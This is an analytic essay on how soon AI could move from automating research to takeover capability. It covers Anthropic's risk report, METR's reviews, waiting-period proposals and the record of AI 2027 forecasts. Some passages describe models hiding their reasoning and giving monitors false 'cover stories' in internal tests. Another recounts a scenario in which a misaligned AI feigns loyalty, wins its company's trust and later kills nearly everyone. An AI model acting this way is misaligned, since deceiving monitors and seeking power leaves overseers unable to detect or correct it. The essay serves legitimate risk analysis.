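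The lack of an announcement from Google is weak evidence. According to the forecasting service FutureSearch, Google DeepMind also has an alert threshold slightly below each of its two levels, and crossing it triggers an internal assessment. Google has announced such crossings for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but it isn't required to. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5 is also too old to be much of a guide to its present models.

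Anthropic's earlier threshold was close to remote work automation for a single occupation, while the new one is based on the pace of research progress. AI might double that pace without being able to replace any one researcher, or it might replace junior researchers while a chip shortage kept the pace from doubling. OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up is also much more demanding than a twofold one. If labour counts for a quarter of research progress and the supply of chips is fixed, a twofold speed-up requires 16 times as much research labour and a fivefold speed-up requires 625 times as much.

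Anthropic made its "may imminently meet" statement in the filing for its stock-market listing. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says only that the models of mid-July had plausibly done so already.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration has a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. The comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, may also be too recent, because programmers were already using AI heavily by the end of it. The speed-up could be larger compared with a time when AI hardly helped.

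A threshold is useful as a warning only if the company keeps it unchanged as its AI gets close to it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change their thresholds when they cross them. Anthropic had a reasonable case for switching to a threshold based on the speed of research, which is closer to what makes automated research dangerous. But anyone who had planned to act when AI could replace a junior researcher now has to judge whether it can without Anthropic's help.

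### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It is less confident in its safeguards, which it considers only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such hidden misalignment. The argument therefore depends mostly on the models being unable or unwilling to cause one.

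Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

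This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing. The company had already raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Webull reported that the company thought its arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the higher rating because of uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

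METR had reached a similar view twice before. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated R&D, because the model wasn't capable enough, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR again based its reassurance on limited ability, and expected that to change within months.

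A simple product shows why this kind of assurance expires:

chance of takeover = chance AI could succeed without countermeasures × chance it would try × chance countermeasures fail

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a company's AI is capable of a takeover, a 20% chance that it would try (borrowing Alexander's figure), and a 50% chance that countermeasures would fail. The chance of a takeover is then 0.1%. If the next few models raise the first figure to 50% and nothing else changes, the chance of a takeover becomes 50 times as high, or 5%. To keep it at 0.1%, the company would have to make the product of the other two figures 50 times smaller before the new models were ready.

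Changes in the first factor also become harder to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept its rating for automated R&D at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Failing a test is good evidence of a model's limits, but once a model passes every test, evaluators need harder ones, which they may not have in time.

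METR published its two reviews of the August report more than three months after mid-July, the date they mainly concern. If takeover capability follows remote work automation by half a year, as in Greenblatt's two medians, more than half of that time would pass before a review with the same delay was published.

Anthropic's timetable for its own precautions is similarly tight. In its roadmap, the company aims to keep central records of all critical AI development, and to use AI to search them for signs of trouble, by January 2027. It aims to broadly improve security by July 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time AI can automate the work of top research teams, but if AI reaches that point in early 2027, the security work may be unfinished.

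### Staff fears about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a false "cover story". Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

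OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. It also said it had already delayed the first stage of training for one model to improve security.

Axios's sources were anonymous and gave no measurements, so their accounts can't show how close the models are to takeover capability. A model that gets around the restrictions in a test may still be far from being able to defeat a government, and the sources agreed that no model yet far surpassed people in virtually every field. Their accounts are more informative about countermeasures, because if models can mislead the people and programs that monitor them, monitoring will reduce the risk less than a company might assume. This is consistent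 with METR's doubts about Anthropic.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. This would limit misuse by outsiders, but it wouldn't delay takeover capability, since a company could still use the models for research. It would mainly delay the public's warning, because offices would have only weaker models and people might not realise that AI could do nearly all remote work until long after it could. The pace of progress is already harder to judge from outside the companies. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was one jump and no lasting acceleration, whereas the internal models make the acceleration clear.

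### How much time a waiting period would add

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, first called for slower progress in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined a law that would include a "waiting period". After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without people being involved or understanding what it does.

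Suppose it takes three successive models to get from automated research to takeover capability, and each must wait before it helps to build the next. If all research stopped during the waits, the gap would grow by:

3 × 60 days = 180 days, or about six months

3 × 90 days = 270 days, or about nine months

This would at least double a half-year gap. But research wouldn't stop, because the company could keep using its previous model. The delay depends on how much better the new one is:

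delay per model = length of wait × (1 − research speed with old model ÷ research speed with new model)

If the new model makes research twice as fast, a 60-day wait delays research by only 30 days, because in that time the company still does work that would take 30 days with the new model. The table gives the total delay for three models. It includes the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment.

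| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old speed | 8 days | 36 days | 54 days |
| 2 times | 21 days | 90 days | 135 days |
| 5 times | 34 days | 144 days | 216 days |
| Research stops during the wait | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |

A waiting period therefore slows a fast takeoff more than a slow one. If each model is only slightly better than the last, the company loses little by using the old one, but there is also less need for the delay.

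Simulations give results of the same order. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier”, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months, so the gap between them would grow by very roughly 1.5 to 3 months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

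Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Lifland's modelling suggests that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying one training run by about six weeks, but its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime.

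### Objections to the waiting period

Most of the critics think the wait is much too short. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock reply that his proposal wouldn't delay superintelligence that long. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a company would have to wait almost six months after each model to delay superintelligence by one year. The required wait is probably longer, since in their results each extra day of waiting adds less delay than the one before.

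Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day version more harshly. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the critical level of ability, in which case six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that the delay could grow over time.

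Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He thinks this probably requires an international agreement, because the United States isn't that far ahead of China. He would pause AI R&D as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They therefore disagree more about how long it will take to learn to make superintelligence safe than about what a waiting period would do. A longer version of Amodei's rule might provide much of the time needed if that takes a year or two, but waiting a few months per model would not if it takes a decade.

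The rule would also need careful wording, because a company could otherwise release many small improvements, none "significantly" better than the last, and never have to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up. The company would file a digital fingerprint of the version with an auditor, and for a fixed number of days could use that version only for safety testing. It could continue training in the meantime. If the rule blocked training too, companies would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate unused, making a sudden jump possible later.

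METR published its two reviews 67 and 83 days after Anthropic released the August report. A 90-day wait would leave time for similar reviews before a model began to help build its successor, but a 14-day wait would be too short unless evaluators already inside the company had started testing during training.

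## Checking earlier forecasts against events

A wait of 60 to 90 days per model matters much more if AI could take over within months of automating research than if a takeover would take a decade. Nobody has observed the time between the two, but forecasters have published dated sequences of milestones, and some of the early dates have passed. Their accuracy on those dates gives some idea of how far to trust the later ones.

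### The sequence in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues published the most detailed of these sequences, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, and has two endings. In the one the writers found more plausible, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival despite signs that its AI is working against the company.

| Date in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast |
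| March 2027 | Superhuman coder: AI does the best programmer's job faster and cheaply |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases a cheap AI that is better than its typical employee |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence, and the last month in which people could plausibly keep control |
| End of 2028 | Factories run by AI make a million robots a month |
| Mid-2030 | AI kills nearly everyone |

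In the other ending, the company slows down, switches to a safer kind of AI and ends up with systems that do what it wants.

The scenario doesn't give a date for remote work automation, but it probably falls in the second half of 2027. In October, leaked tests show that OpenBrain's newest AI could do most white-collar jobs. By December its successor "could plausibly launch an overt coup", although people could probably still switch it off. So AI becomes capable of a takeover at most a few months after it automates remote work. Using 2030 as the date when a takeover first becomes possible would be more than two years too late.

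### Why the AI waits

Lifland explained the delay in episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety. The AI loses very little by waiting, because people are already unlikely to take back control. Meanwhile, it can direct people, and later robots, to build the factories and power plants it would need to survive alone. Lifland considered two reasons for it to hurry but treated neither as strong. Some galaxies move out of reach every year, though they are a tiny share of what the AI could have, and a natural disaster might upset its plans.

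The AI doesn't try to escape from OpenBrain. AI companies control most of the chips, so an escaped AI would fall behind the ones still inside, and people might unite against it if they noticed the escape. By staying, it can win the trust of the company and then of the government.

The waiting time is one of the least supported numbers in the scenario. Lifland said the authors hadn't thought much about the exact timing. He also found it odd that an AI would be sure of its control over people but not yet sure it could manage without them. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, since keeping people alive would take few of its resources. A takeover might therefore not have as clear a date as it does in the scenario.

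### Grading the first year

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with events. The group measured the pace of progress, where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. In its simplest form:

pace = time a change takes in the scenario ÷ time it takes in reality

For example, the leading company's value reaches $500 billion in June 2025 in the scenario, about two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after about six months, which gives a pace of roughly a third. Other predictions did better:

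| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Lead over the next company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The group also judged that the scenario had been broadly right about AI agents, which were impressive but unreliable, yet still used in many companies. Computing power also grew mostly as predicted, except perhaps the amount used in the largest single training run.

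The group put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. It averaged over categories of prediction so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, wouldn't dominate. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. For time horizon, the pace was 104% of that in a typical run of the group's original model, but 66% of that in the curve it had published, which contained an error.

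In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, partly because progress had sped up and partly because they had dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had turned out well below the forecast. Their biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had grown much less than they expected, according to the survey they had chosen to measure it. China also hadn't merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted, and American companies had weaker security than it described. These errors matter for predicting how governments would react but have little bearing on how fast AI improves.

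The blog Second Thoughts made a more serious criticism, that the 65% mostly reflected things like test scores and data-centre construction, which aren't directly related to what AI can do in the real world. By the group's own estimate, the speed-up from AI in software research was only 17% of what it had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue does reflect real use, but the speed-up matters more for the gap between milestones, because it makes the scenario's later milestones come so quickly. Part of the shortfall arose because the scenario had started from too high an estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, which the group later lowered.

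By November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by an amount the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. If METR is right, reality is now ahead of the scenario on the measure where it had lagged most. However, the estimate is for one company and has a wide range, and Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

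### What the early dates can't test

In February, the group stretched the rest of the scenario to fit the slower pace. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted speed, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027. When the group allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

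This assumes that a forecaster who was wrong by some factor about 2025 will be wrong by the same factor about the later steps. But people did most of the research in 2025, whereas the later steps depend on how well AI can do it. Suppose one forecaster expects superintelligence a year after automated coding and another expects it after ten years. If both correctly predicted $18 billion of revenue for 2025, that gives no reason to favor either of them.

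Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in the scenario that their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards. They thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than they described, so the progress they described for that year could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Scoring well on the 2025 predictions does almost nothing to narrow that range.

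The claims about the AI's goals are even harder to check. A LessWrong reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. Researchers might eventually measure alignment by examining a model's internal workings, but nobody has yet scored the part of the scenario in which a powerful AI becomes hostile.

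The 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, also has a mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the series' major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The clearly wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. The scorecard also lists in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to reinterpret a prediction later.

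### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have changed their dates several times since the scenario came out. The table gives their medians where they published them. A superhuman coder is similar to an Automated Coder (AC) but somewhat harder to reach.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 | |
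| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 | Corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding agents |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | New evidence and new methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | Same | METR's report on Anthropic |

In 2025 the forecasts moved to later dates, but by less than press coverage suggested. Lifland told AXRP that the group's website had at first displayed his own forecast, which journalists attributed to Kokotajlo. Comparing the scenario's 2027 with Lifland's 2032 would suggest a delay of five years, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two years, from 2028 to 2030.

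In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts back towards earlier dates, mainly because of the faster trend in time horizon and because Kokotajlo was impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his requirement for AC. They also gave a little weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting automated research even sooner, though they noted that many other researchers disagreed.

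From December to August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians stayed two to two and a half years apart, although the two forecasters shared a model and saw the same evidence. A reader remarked on this in August, and Lifland agreed that it was somewhat concerning. The evidence changed both forecasts but didn't resolve their disagreement. They didn't both expect automated research in the same year until November. Other people's forecasts moved too, and by 19 November Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

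### Older forecasts

Three years after the 2023 dialogue, AI has not reached the milestone of being able to do 99% of the remote jobs that existed then. The best agent completes about two in five freelance projects, and none has met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. This is still consistent with Kokotajlo's forecast, which had a median of late 2027. If each forecaster had expected a constant yearly chance of reaching the milestone, the chance of not reaching it within three years would have been 59% on Kokotajlo's median, 85% on Cotra's and 95% on Erdil's. The outcome so far was therefore only about 1.4 times as likely under Cotra's forecast as under Kokotajlo's.

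Later revisions favor Kokotajlo's forecast. Cotra and Erdil have moved to earlier dates, and AI Futures Project now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028. But these are still opinions, and the AI Futures Project estimate is partly Kokotajlo's own. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, his 2023 forecast will look too early, though a median is supposed to be too early half the time. Nobody can yet check his claim that the ability to overpower humanity would follow within the same year.

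Cotra's earlier "biological anchors" model estimated the computation needed for powerful AI by comparing it with brains. In a review quoted by another LessWrong reader of the group's grading, Alexander wrote that Cotra had predicted spending and the price of computation quite well, but had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate gives a 3.7-fold improvement and the true rate a 243-fold one. Cotra had said she was least certain about this number. One bad input can spoil a forecast even if most of the others are good, and forecasts of the time between milestones depend on several inputs that are at least as uncertain.

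Greenblatt made a different kind of error when he underestimated how much longer AI's time horizon is on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks. His later estimate of the ratio was five times his original one, and he wrote for Redwood Research that a ratio well above 100 was plausible. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, a fivefold error amounts to misjudging progress by about nine months. But he was mainly wrong about which tasks AI would be good at. A forecaster who makes that mistake could predict AI's average ability correctly and still get the order of the milestones wrong.

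In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of the years up to 2026. It anticipated AI reasoning in written steps, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He and his co-authors admit that it also got many things wrong. This record is a good reason to take his view of the next few years seriously, but it doesn't test his judgement about AI that does its own research.

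### Do frequent revisions mean the methods are weak?

In a field that moves this fast, a forecaster who never changed a date would probably be ignoring evidence, but repeated changes can also show that the forecasting method is unstable. One reader of the February grading asked how much the group's estimates would change with each new piece of data, and whether people would be able to anticipate large changes. Another forecaster, commenting on Kokotajlo and colleagues' April update, corrected a description of their own views and admitted that those views "aren't that stable on reflection".

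There is a rough test for whether a probability has moved too much. If a forecaster uses evidence well, the squares of all the changes, added up until the answer is known, should on average equal:

*p* × (1 − *p*)

If a forecaster uses evidence well, the squared changes in a probability should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the question resolves, where *p* is the first probability. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, so the expected total is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A direct rise to 50%, the middle of the group's November range, contributes 0.3² = 0.09. If he then went back to 20% and up to 50% again, the total would be 0.27, which would start to look like overreaction. Good use of evidence could produce the movement so far, but one question isn't enough to show that it did.

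In 2025 the forecast dates moved later mostly because people found mistakes in the model. Lifland credits Peter Johnson, and then the blogger titotal, with pointing out problems. He accepted some of titotal's technical points but rejected nearly all of the argument that such forecasts have little value. The 2025 revisions are evidence that the methods were weak, since the errors had been there from the start, but also that the forecasters were willing to correct them in public. The 2026 revisions mostly followed new measurements, which are a good reason to change a forecast.

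In 2025 the model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland set his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. By August 2026 he was glad he had chosen the later date, and he made a similar adjustment that month. Less than three months later, he expected a harder milestone in 2027. If unknown errors can go either way, always choosing later dates doesn't protect against them, so a wider range would be safer.

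Estimates of the gap itself have been tested much less against events. *AI 2027* puts nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for roughly the same interval was about a year, and Lifland's was about two. Those changes came from rebuilding the model. METR's report in the autumn was the first strong test of how much AI speeds up its own development, and the group's model did badly, predicting too little acceleration. That error supports a shorter gap, but it is also a reason to distrust any precise figure from the model, including one just adjusted to fit the new result.
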